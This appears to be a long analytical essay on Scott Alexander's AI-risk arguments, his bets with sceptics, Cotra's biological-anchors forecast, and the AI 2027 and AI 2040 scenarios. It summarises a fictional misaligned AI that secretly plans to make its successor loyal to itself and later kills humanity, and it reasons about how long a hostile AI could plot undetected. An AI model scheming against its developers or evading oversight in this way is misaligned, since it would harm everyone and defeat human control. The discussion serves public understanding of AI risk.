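He has a point. A forecaster's percentages are informative when there are many of them, because people can check whether the things given a 20% chance happen about a fifth of the time. The ACX contests score people on dozens of questions for this reason. Nobody can score a forecast of extinction that way, and the forecasters who do well on elections have done badly on AI progress. But a government that decides how much to spend on AI safety is acting as if the risk has some size, even if nobody writes down an estimate, and writing one down at least lets other people dispute it.

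### Cowen's radical uncertainty

Alexander had made a similar argument three years earlier against Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University who writes the blog Marginal Revolution. In a March 2023 essay that The Free Press later reprinted as *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023), Cowen argued that nobody can foresee what a radical technology will do. He gave the example of the printing press. No one at the start had any real idea of the changes it would bring, which included the scientific revolution and the writings of Lenin and Hitler, but he thought anyone redoing history would keep it. He recommended "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario is unlikely, including one where AI kills everyone. He also warned that destruction is easier to imagine than creation, so people who think about the future for a long time tend to talk themselves into pessimism.

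In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Alexander summed up this reasoning as "we have no idea what will happen, therefore it'll be fine". He objected that if astronomers saw an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth, nobody would be reassured by having no idea what it was going to do.

Alexander considered three better arguments that Cowen might have had in mind, and objected to each. The first was that things hardly ever kill humanity, so the base rate is low. Alexander replied that the rate depends on which things one counts. None of the hundred or so major inventions since farming began killed everyone, which suggests a risk near 0%. But about a dozen times, a species has given rise to a more intelligent one that then wiped it out, which suggests a risk near 100%. The second argument was that extinction is only one of a hundred possible futures. Alexander objected that,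 by this reasoning, the starship would become safer whenever someone thought of another thing the aliens might want, such as converts to their religion or uranium for their reactor. The third was that a danger can be treated as zero until someone proves it. Alexander said doctors had made that mistake when they told people there was no evidence that the new coronavirus spread between humans.

Cowen had called the risk a "distant possibility", and Alexander wanted to know whether this meant 33% (Alexander's own estimate at the time), 5% or 1%.

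This is a good reply to "radical agnosticism", but it doesn't address a part of the essay that Alexander didn't quote. Cowen imagines readers asking whether he would board a plane if he had no idea whether it could land. He answers that staying on the ground isn't an option. Americans have spent their lives in an unusual calm, with their country dominant and technology changing slowly, and he thinks that calm is ending whatever they do about AI. So waiting would mean upheaval without the benefits of AI, and China may build it first. He saw no prospect of international cooperation. He does support work on alignment and has funded some of it.

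That argument is about what to do, and Cowen doesn't infer that AI is safe from our ignorance of its effects. But to choose between two upheavals, he has to judge how bad each is likely to be. He predicts that the good from AI will considerably outweigh the bad, and it is hard to see how someone who is agnostic about extinction can be confident of that.

Alexander's rule for total ignorance, that a statement one knows nothing about should get a probability of 50%, also has a problem. The result depends on which statement one starts with, since "AI kills everyone", "AI makes everyone rich" and "AI changes very little" can't all have a 50% chance. Alexander reached his 33% by thinking about the question for a long time, which Cowen distrusts, and not by applying this rule.

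Cowen did not change his mind. In May 2023 he went on Russ Roberts's podcast *EconTalk*. According to the episode description, which he posted in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), he argued that people worried about AI risk need a more convincing case and are too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state over a risk that is far from certain.

### Is the fear a sales pitch?

Some critics focus more on who benefits from the fear. Philip Ball's article for Prospect, *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls AI doom a story that the industry has imposed. In October 2026, Alexander answered this kind of charge, which he had heard in several versions, in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. In one version, companies talk about the danger to advertise their products, since an AI capable of killing everyone could also handle a firm's paperwork. In another, they want to distract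 people from present harms such as plagiarism and water use. The most popular version is regulatory capture, in which frightened governments let a few well-connected companies build AI and ban everyone else from doing so.

His main evidence is that people with nothing to sell are just as worried. In 2024 Grace and colleagues surveyed 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at big AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and 72% said safety research should get higher priority. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning, both began campaigning about the danger in 2023, and Hinton left Google to do it. Daniel Kokotajlo, Alexander's co-author on AI 2027, quit OpenAI in 2024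 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in equity. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, saying it was "gambling with our lives".

Alexander also points out that some of the executives were worried before they had companies. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, discussed the risk from superintelligence with Yudkowsky in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he had no job in the technology industry. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he worried about an arms race and hired an adviser who proposed that the labs form a coalition. The adviser recalled that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept asking how this would help them raise money and win.

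This is strong evidence that the fear is sincere and didn't start as marketing. It is weaker evidence against regulatory capture, because an executive can sincerely believe that AI is dangerous and still favour rules that happen to hurt smaller rivals. Checking for that requires reading the proposed rules. Motives also don't settle whether the danger is real. Alexander notes in passing that Yann LeCun, who shared the award with Hinton and Bengio and isn't worried, runs a $3 billion AI company, but neither LeCun's financial stake nor Amodei's shows that his view is wrong.

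Some of the people who call AI safety a "psyop" are open to the same suspicion. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, found that industry insiders and political groups with their own reasons for wanting AI left unregulated were promoting the claim. He grants that well-funded groups are also promoting warnings about AI risk.

### Marcus and the simple mistakes

By the time Pinker asked for bets on checkable predictions, Alexander had already won one. The bet grew out of his dispute with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who often publishes simple questions that the latest AI gets wrong. In January 2020 Marcus showed that GPT-2 could not add one trophy to two. He concluded that training bigger networks on more text had failed to produce understanding, and that it was time to invest in different approaches.

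In *My Bet*, published on Astral Codex Ten in June 2022, Alexander gave an advanced version of GPT-3 nine of the prompts that GPT-2 had failed. He also tried a similar question each time, in case OpenAI had patched the famous ones. The model got between five and seven right, depending on how strict the grading was. Marcus had since published a list of the original GPT-3's failures, and the newer version scored 4.5 out of 6 on prompts from that list. Alexander predicted that each new list of failures would likewise last only a year or two, until a bigger model came out.

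Alexander marked the model's answers himself and was sometimes generous. When it continued "I grew up in Trenton" with a line about speaking fluent Spanish, he defended the answer by arguing that nobody from New Jersey boasts of speaking fluent English. He also conceded that the results didn't prove Marcus wrong, since one could fix the faults of ELIZA, a primitive chatbot, one at a time without making it intelligent.

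Marcus made a similar reply, which Alexander quotes in Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*. He agreed that a right answer had become more likely on any given example, but saw no reason to think the underlying problem had gone away. In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus objected that Alexander had portrayed him as claiming to "prove" that purely statistical AI was a dead end. A later comment on Astral Codex Ten, apparently by Marcus, says his main claim in 2022 was that scaling up training data alone would not solve reasoning or hallucinations, the false statements that models make up. This claim is hard to test because companies have also changed much else about their models. It is also less reassuring than it may sound, because AI can still improve by other methods.

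### The image bet

DALL-E 2, the leading image generator in the spring of 2022, was bad at compositionality, or putting the parts of a description together correctly. Asked for a fox wearing lipstick, it tended to put the lipstick on someone else. Alexander expected a few months of research to fix most such problems. A commenter called Vitor thought they reflected a fundamental gap in these systems and might be as hard to solve as building human-level AI, so the two bet $100 on who was right.

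The prompts asked for:

- a woman in a library, in stained glass, with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth
- a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat, as an oil painting
- a child crossing a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail, as digital art
- an astronaut in space holding a fox that is wearing lipstick, as a 3D render
- a farmer in a cathedral with a red basketball, in pixel art.

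On 1 June 2025 the best available model would make ten images for each prompt. Alexander would win if, on at least three of the five prompts, one of the ten images was right in every detail. The writer Gwern would settle any disagreement.

Alexander declared victory that September in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. He said Google's Imagen had got the cat, llama and basketball pictures right. Imagen would not generate people, so he had replaced them with robots. His readers objected, and Edwin Chen of the data-labelling company Surge AI had his professional evaluators check the pictures. They accepted only the cat. The llama had no clear bell on its tail, the robot did not look much like a farmer, and the ball was more orange than red. Alexander withdrew the claim and agreed to wait.

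| Date | Model | Prompts passed | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3, later cut to 1 | Alexander, then Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 | Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | ChatGPT 4o | 5 | Alexander; Gwern confirmed the win |

In July 2025, Alexander reported in Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* that ChatGPT 4o got all five pictures right on the first try. The basketball's colour was still a little doubtful, and Gwern was willing to call it red because the whole picture had a yellow tint, but Alexander would have won without that picture.

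Alexander was clearly right that ordinary progress would solve the problem, and Vitor was wrong to think it might take human-level AI. But Alexander had first expected it to take a few months. Even by his own marking it took about two and a half years, so he won only because the bet allowed three. His premature claim that Imagen had succeeded also misled him about the pace of progress, because he took it as evidence that AI was moving faster than expected. The result can't show that scale alone was enough, since the terms allowed any model, however its makers had improved it.

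The bet also has no direct bearing on whether AI would be hostile, because it tested what a model can do, and hostility depends on its goals. Capability matters to Alexander's case because an AI too weak to threaten anyone is safe whatever its goals are. His wins make it harder to believe that AI will stall at some obvious human skill, but a sceptic could have lost all of these arguments about capability and still be right that AI won't turn on people. Some of the progress may even make AI safer, since a model that understands exactly what people mean is less likely to do harm by misunderstanding them.

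Marcus, who was not part of the bet, accepted in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* that Alexander had won on its specific terms, but denied that this made compositionality a solved problem. Alexander had supplied some evidence for Marcus's view when he asked ChatGPT 4o for a picture of a fox in lipstick with a basketball under its arm, a newspaper announcing Alexander's win, and a raven on its shoulder holding a key, and the model didn't get it quite right. Alexander compared this to a person trying to remember a long instruction after hearing it once, and expected better planning to fix it.

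Even rare mistakes would limit the danger from a hostile AI, because it could plot in secret only as long as it never gave itself away. If it had a 99% chance of going unnoticed each day, independent of other days, it would have only about a 37% chance of lasting a hundred days (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). Alexander's hope for a warning shot depends on slips of this kind.

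## AI 2027 and the forecasting of dates

Alexander's bets with sceptics were about particular skills. Forecasting when AGI will arrive is harder, because nobody knows what it takes to build it. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at the effective-altruist foundation Open Philanthropy, tried to address this by starting from the human brain. Alexander reviewed Cotra's 169-page report for lay readers in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* in 2022.

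### Biological anchors

Cotra measured computation in FLOPs, which are single arithmetic operations. The brain has about 10¹⁵ synapses. Each fires about once a second, and each firing performs perhaps one FLOP, so the brain runs at roughly 10¹⁵ FLOPs a second. Cotra guessed that AI would be about a tenth as efficient as nature, which raised the figure to 10¹⁶ FLOPs a second.

Training an AI takes far more computation than running it. How much more depends partly on how long the AI waits to learn whether it did well. That might be a second for a slot machine and ten years for a new company. Cotra estimated that training would take 10³⁰ FLOPs if the wait is minutes, 10³³ if it is hours and 10³⁶ if it is years. She also tried three other "anchors". A human childhood comes to about 10²⁴ FLOPs of brain activity. All the animal brains in evolutionary history come to about 10⁴¹, if one treats every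 animal as a nematode worm. An estimate from the size of the human genome gave 10³³.

To turn these numbers into dates, Cotra estimated when the largest training budget would cover the cost of the computation. In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOPs, so 10³³ would have cost ten quadrillion dollars. She assumed that the price would halve every two and a half years, and that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years. She also assumed that the largest training budget would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years. Her weighted average of the anchors gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

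Alexander worried that Cotra's method might resemble a Victorian scientist noticing that the moon travels through space, working out when ships will be as big as the moon, and predicting space travel in 2052. Yudkowsky had made a similar objection, pointing out that the brain runs on 20 watts but nobody concludes that AGI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. He expected researchers to find a more efficient route that Cotra's method couldn't foresee, so he thought her date was too late.

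Alexander also tried changing Cotra's assumptions. He sped up algorithmic progress but cut the budgets and slowed the fall in prices, and the median moved only to about 2065. Because these changes partly cancelled out, the forecast looked sturdy, but the test couldn't show how much it depended on any one assumption.

In February 2026 Alexander returned to the subject in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, using John Crox's comparison of the forecast with events from 2020 to 2025. Cotra had been close on spending and chip prices but badly wrong on algorithms. She expected them to become about 30% more efficient each year, and the real figure was about 200%. Her main source had measured how fast researchers reduced the computation needed to match a 2012 image classifier, and progress on that easy task was much slower than progress at the frontier. Cotra had said that she spent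 less time on this part of the model than on any other.

Together with some smaller errors, this meant that "effective compute", or computation adjusted for how well algorithms use it, grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOPs to train, so Cotra's middle estimate of 10³³ was ten billion times as much. Growing that much takes 18 years at 3.6-fold a year and less than ten at 10.7-fold. Cotra's median was later than this suggests because some of her anchors were much larger and she expected spending to slow down. When Crox put the real numbers into a 2023 version of the model, the estimate moved from 2043 to 2030.

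Alexander finds this encouraging, because the method was nearly right and one bad number spoiled it. But 2030 hasn't come yet, so the corrected model can so far be compared only with current opinion. Matching that is a weak test, since a model with several adjustable numbers can often be made to do so.

Astral Codex Ten commenters raised a version of this worry. One suspected that social pressure had set Cotra's date, and that if she had got algorithms right, she would have adjusted something else to keep the answer respectable. Alexander replied that she had only one usable study, and that even rounding its number up would have given a date far too late. The commenter answered that Cotra later shortened her timeline through about five other changes, so she had had some freedom. Alexander noted in *Open Thread 422* that another reader had pointed out that she estimated AI's inefficiency partly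 by comparing kidneys with dialysis machines, which would have given much the same answer twenty years earlier or later. Alexander asked whether everyone had missed this.

### Who wrote AI 2027

Daniel Kokotajlo used a different method in 2021 when he wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story of where he thought AI was going. Alexander said in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo "got it all right", then listed exceptions. America restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, not in mid-2024 as the story had it. AI beat people at the board game *Diplomacy* three years earlier than he predicted, and the flood of AI propaganda he expected never came. The record is still impressive for a forecast written before ChatGPT existed, but Alexander was working with Kokotajlo when he assessed it, and the story's last year and a half had not happened yet.

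OpenAI hired Kokotajlo a year after the story came out. After leaving in 2024, he founded a nonprofit, the AI Futures Project, to write the sequel, which it published as *AI 2027* on 3 April 2025. According to the project's credits page, Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean wrote the content. Lifland is a highly ranked forecaster, Larsen had founded an AI safety lobbying group, and Dean specialises in chips. Alexander volunteered to rewrite their material in an engaging style, and according to the page "the fun parts of the text are his and the boring parts are ours". Alexander disclaims credit for the forecast and for most of the writing. He was still listed as a co-author, and he compared himself on the publicity tour to a Hollywood actor helping a famine expert get attention.

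The team tested its ideas in more than a dozen tabletop exercises, in which people play governments and companies during the development of AGI. The exercises start in April 2027 of the story because the team thinks its predictions are not anywhere near robust after that point.

### From automated coding to two endings

The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, through a series of AI agents. In 2025 and 2026 the agents are useful but unreliable. By early 2027 they program better than the company's engineers, and China steals a copy of one.

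Programming is only part of AI research, since someone also has to decide which experiments to run and find the computing power for them. A commenter on Interconnects, who considers the scenario aggressive but plausible, explains how superhuman coders could still speed up the rest. Once such coders exist, people working without AI might need another five years to automate the remaining research. If the coders' help makes research go five times as fast, that work takes one year, and each new system shortens the time left. Critics doubt that the speed-up would be so large, because faster programmers don't make experiments run faster. When Dwarkesh Patel kept raising bottlenecks on his podcast, Kokotajlo answered that the model already includes them and that progress in it would be even faster without them.

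In the story, the next agents take over the research, and one of them, Agent-4, is misaligned. OpenBrain is using Agent-4 to design its successor, and Agent-4 plans to make that successor loyal to itself. Alexander's own plan to have AIs solve alignment runs the same risk. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* quotes a passage in which there are 400,000 copies of Agent-5 by November 2027. Each is twice as far beyond the best human genius as that genius is beyond an ordinary OpenBrain scientist.

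The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* has two endings, which diverge when staff find evidence against Agent-4 and a committee has to decide whether to keep using it. In one ending, the committee keeps using it for fear of losing to China. Agent-5 then wins everyone's trust, spreads through the economy and the military, and makes a deal with its Chinese counterpart. Their joint successor covers the prairies with factories and, in mid-2030, releases biological weapons that kill nearly everyone. In the other ending, the company shuts Agent-4 down, goes back to a model whose reasoning people can read, and builds a superintelligence that obeys its makers. Humanity survives, but a small group of executives and officials controls the most powerful technology in history.

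### Why the title was earlier than the forecast

The intelligence explosion is the period when AI rapidly improves itself past human level. While the team was writing AI 2027, Kokotajlo, the lead author, moved his median date for it to 2028, meaning he gave even odds that it would happen by then. The others had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. They kept 2027 in the scenario because it was still Kokotajlo's mode, his single most likely year, and because changing it would have been annoying. Alexander suggested reading the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning there is about one chance in five that things go at least this fast.

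A forecast's mode, its single most likely date, comes before its median when the forecast has a long tail of late dates. In August 2026, Lifland gave a 10% chance that programming would be automated by June 2027, a 50% chance by January 2030 and a 90% chance by October 2070. His 90% date is about four decades after his median, while his 10% date is less than three years before it.

In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander gives 2034 as his median date for AGI. His definition of AGI differs from the milestones in the AI 2027 scenario, so the dates aren't strictly comparable. Still, he thinks the scenario he helped write probably places events several years too early.

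Readers could easily miss the distinction, and the team didn't always make it clear. The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) quotes Kokotajlo as predicting AIs "better than humans at everything by the end of 2027 or so", with no mention of a later median. It also calls the scenario rigorously researched science fiction. According to Rodriguez and Cox of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, millions of people read the scenario, including Vice President Vance.

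A vivid story can persuade people more than its evidence justifies, which is more worrying given that audience. Each added detail makes a story easier to picture but less likely to be true. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole story has only an 11% chance of being true. Alexander's defence is that a concrete scenario gets people to say exactly where they disagree. The team also offered $100 for each error found, at least $250 to anyone who changed its mind on an important forecast, and $2,500 for a good rival scenario. This is more than most forecasters do, though it mainly helps readers who go on to the supplements.

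### Two attacks on the timeline

In June 2025 the pseudonymous physicist titotal took up the offer to find errors, in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. The team had extrapolated METR's time horizons, and one version of its model assumed that each doubling of the horizon would take 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes T months, all the later ones together finish within

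T × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 10T.

So if T is four and a half months, the horizon becomes infinite in less than four years, even if today's AI can only do tasks that take a few seconds. Titotal objected that the starting point barely mattered and that the curve fitted past data poorly. The team had also published a graph that didn't match its own model.

The team replied that the horizon has to shoot up at some point, because an AI that can do everything a person can would be able to handle tasks of any length. That is a reason to expect the curve to bend, but not a reason to expect it at any particular time or to choose the 10% figure. The team corrected errors and released a new model in December 2025. By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, were themselves calling the disagreement over the bend a huge weakness of the method, and they added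 other ways of estimating a date.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute the scenario's whole picture of AI. They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform the economy because factories had to be rebuilt around it. They expect AI to spread just as slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous, and think people can stay in control throughout. Alexander helped write the project's reply, *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which argued that people were already adopting AI much faster than this, even in cautious professions such as medicine.

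The adoption of AI in programming supports the reply. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) notes that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had annualised revenue of over $2.5 billion nine months after its release. Programmers may be unusually quick to adopt software, though, and hospitals may still take decades. A bigger problem for Narayanan and Kapoor is that the scenario's crucial steps happen inside an AI company, whose work doesn't depend on hospitals adopting AI. Their argument works better against the prediction that most of the economy will be automated by about 2029, though Alexander allows for slow adoption there too.

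### How the predictions have done

AI 2027 contains enough numerical predictions for people to check it as the dates pass. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that AI was progressing at about 65% of the predicted pace.

| Measure | Predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
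| OpenAI's annualised revenue at the end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| First AI company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

Most of the qualitative predictions were accurate. AI 2027 described agents that could order food or manage a spreadsheet but struggled to attract users, which is roughly what happened in 2025. Time horizons were growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the team's model, but at only 0.66 times the pace shown in the mistaken graph that the public had seen.

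In the scenario, AI progresses from automated coding to superintelligence over the course of 2027, which begins 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, those 21 months become about 32, so the transition would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo moved this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 to allow for slower growth in computing power and staff.

The team graded its own predictions, and its 65% average included a large miss. The rest of the scenario depends on "uplift", the amount by which AI speeds up AI companies' own software work. A writer at Second Thoughts noted that, by the team's estimate, uplift had reached only 17% of the predicted level, and that the 65% came mainly from measures such as benchmark scores and data centres. One of the scenario's authors replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the prediction, which matters because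 customers pay for what AI can actually do. As data for 2026 came in, the team raised its overall grade to about 75% in July and to between 70% and 90% in August.

### The dates move out and back

The team's forecasts moved later during 2025 and earlier during 2026. Most are for an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. The November forecast is for a more advanced system, a "superhuman AI researcher", which a company would prefer to the world's best human researchers working without AI.

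| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | intelligence explosion | 2028 | later than Kokotajlo's |
| December 2025 | automated coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | automated coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | superhuman AI researcher | likely in 2027 | likely in 2027 |

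In April, after new models had kept up the fast growth in time horizons, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, based on his own impression of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. At his new doubling time, that second change alone brings his forecast forward by about six months.

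For August the team preferred a method based on uplift. If AI makes programmers *u* times as fast, the simple version assumes that *u* − 1 doubles at a steady rate until *u* reaches 20. Kokotajlo put *u* at 2 and the doubling time at five months, which gives 5 × log₂(19) ≈ 21 months, or May 2028. (His overall median is earlier because he also weighs other evidence.) As with Cotra's algorithms, much depends on a number that nobody has measured well. A METR study had estimated *u* at between 1.04 and 1.2, probably too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees, who may be too enthusiastic, reported about 4. Starting from 1.2 gives the spring of 2029, and starting from 4 gives September 2027.

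METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice the historical rate, and guessed that AI itself had caused about 80% of the acceleration. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, reached five months earlier than in the AI 2027 scenario. In August their model, even on Kokotajlo's settings, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down, and they put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

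Most of their simple extrapolations give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028, and their full model gives February 2027 when fitted to METR's figure. This agreement offers only limited reassurance, because the methods rely heavily on METR's estimate and on Anthropic's accounts of its own work. METR said it would not be surprised by any rate from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. The team also published in a hurry and warned of possible errors. In February, AI's effect on research was the scenario's least accurate prediction, but nine months later a closely related measure was ahead of schedule. Some of that change is probably real progress, and some may come from the difficulty of measuring AI's effect on research.

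The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the team has moved its forecast in the right direction but a little too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and complains that people needed METR to tell them what the companies had been saying for months. He also reports that Paul Christiano, who argued against Yudkowsky that takeoff would be gradual, now thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months and wants a pause. Alexander gave his median of 2034 in June, before METR's report.

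### Alexander and AI 2040

After the launch, Alexander moved much of his AI writing to the project's blog for a while. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Futures Blogging And AMA* lists three early posts that he wrote or co-wrote, on time horizons, reactions to the scenario, and why America will probably stay ahead of China. The first suggested that time horizons might be doubling faster than every seven months, METR's headline figure, and OpenAI's next models, released days later, fitted the faster curve. The AI Futures Project's list of posts from December 2025 to October 2026 does not name Alexander as an author.

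The successor to *AI 2027*, *AI 2040: Plan A*, came out on 9 July 2026. Its named authors are Kokotajlo, Larsen, Lifland, Dean, Ryan Greenblatt and Brendan Halstead. Alexander says in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that it includes some of his writing, but less than *AI 2027* does. He and the team decided not to list him as a co-author, partly so that he could discuss it freely.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, America and China agree to put nearly all advanced chips in data centres that both can inspect. The team thinks inspectors could trace 98.5% of existing chips, and that anyone who cheated with the rest would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. The two countries raise the permitted level of AI capability together and stop in the mid-2030s at systems about as clever as the greatest human geniuses. They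 keep these systems under heavy guard and use them to work on alignment. Superintelligence arrives in 2040; without the deal, it would have arrived in 2030.

The plan is close to Alexander's hope of using weaker AIs to make stronger ones safe, and it uses a treaty to secure the time to do so. It also answers some of the objections to a pause, since neither side has to trust the other. But it assumes that America makes only good decisions. One commenter on the project's blog doubted that politicians would accept the project's view of AI by 2028, and thought they might take over the companies instead.

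The plan depends on equipment for monitoring the data centres, which would take one or two years to get ready. That may be too late if a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, so Lifland and colleagues now want the whole industry to pause first and governments to negotiate the agreement afterwards. Alexander has recommended grants to groups that are building the equipment.
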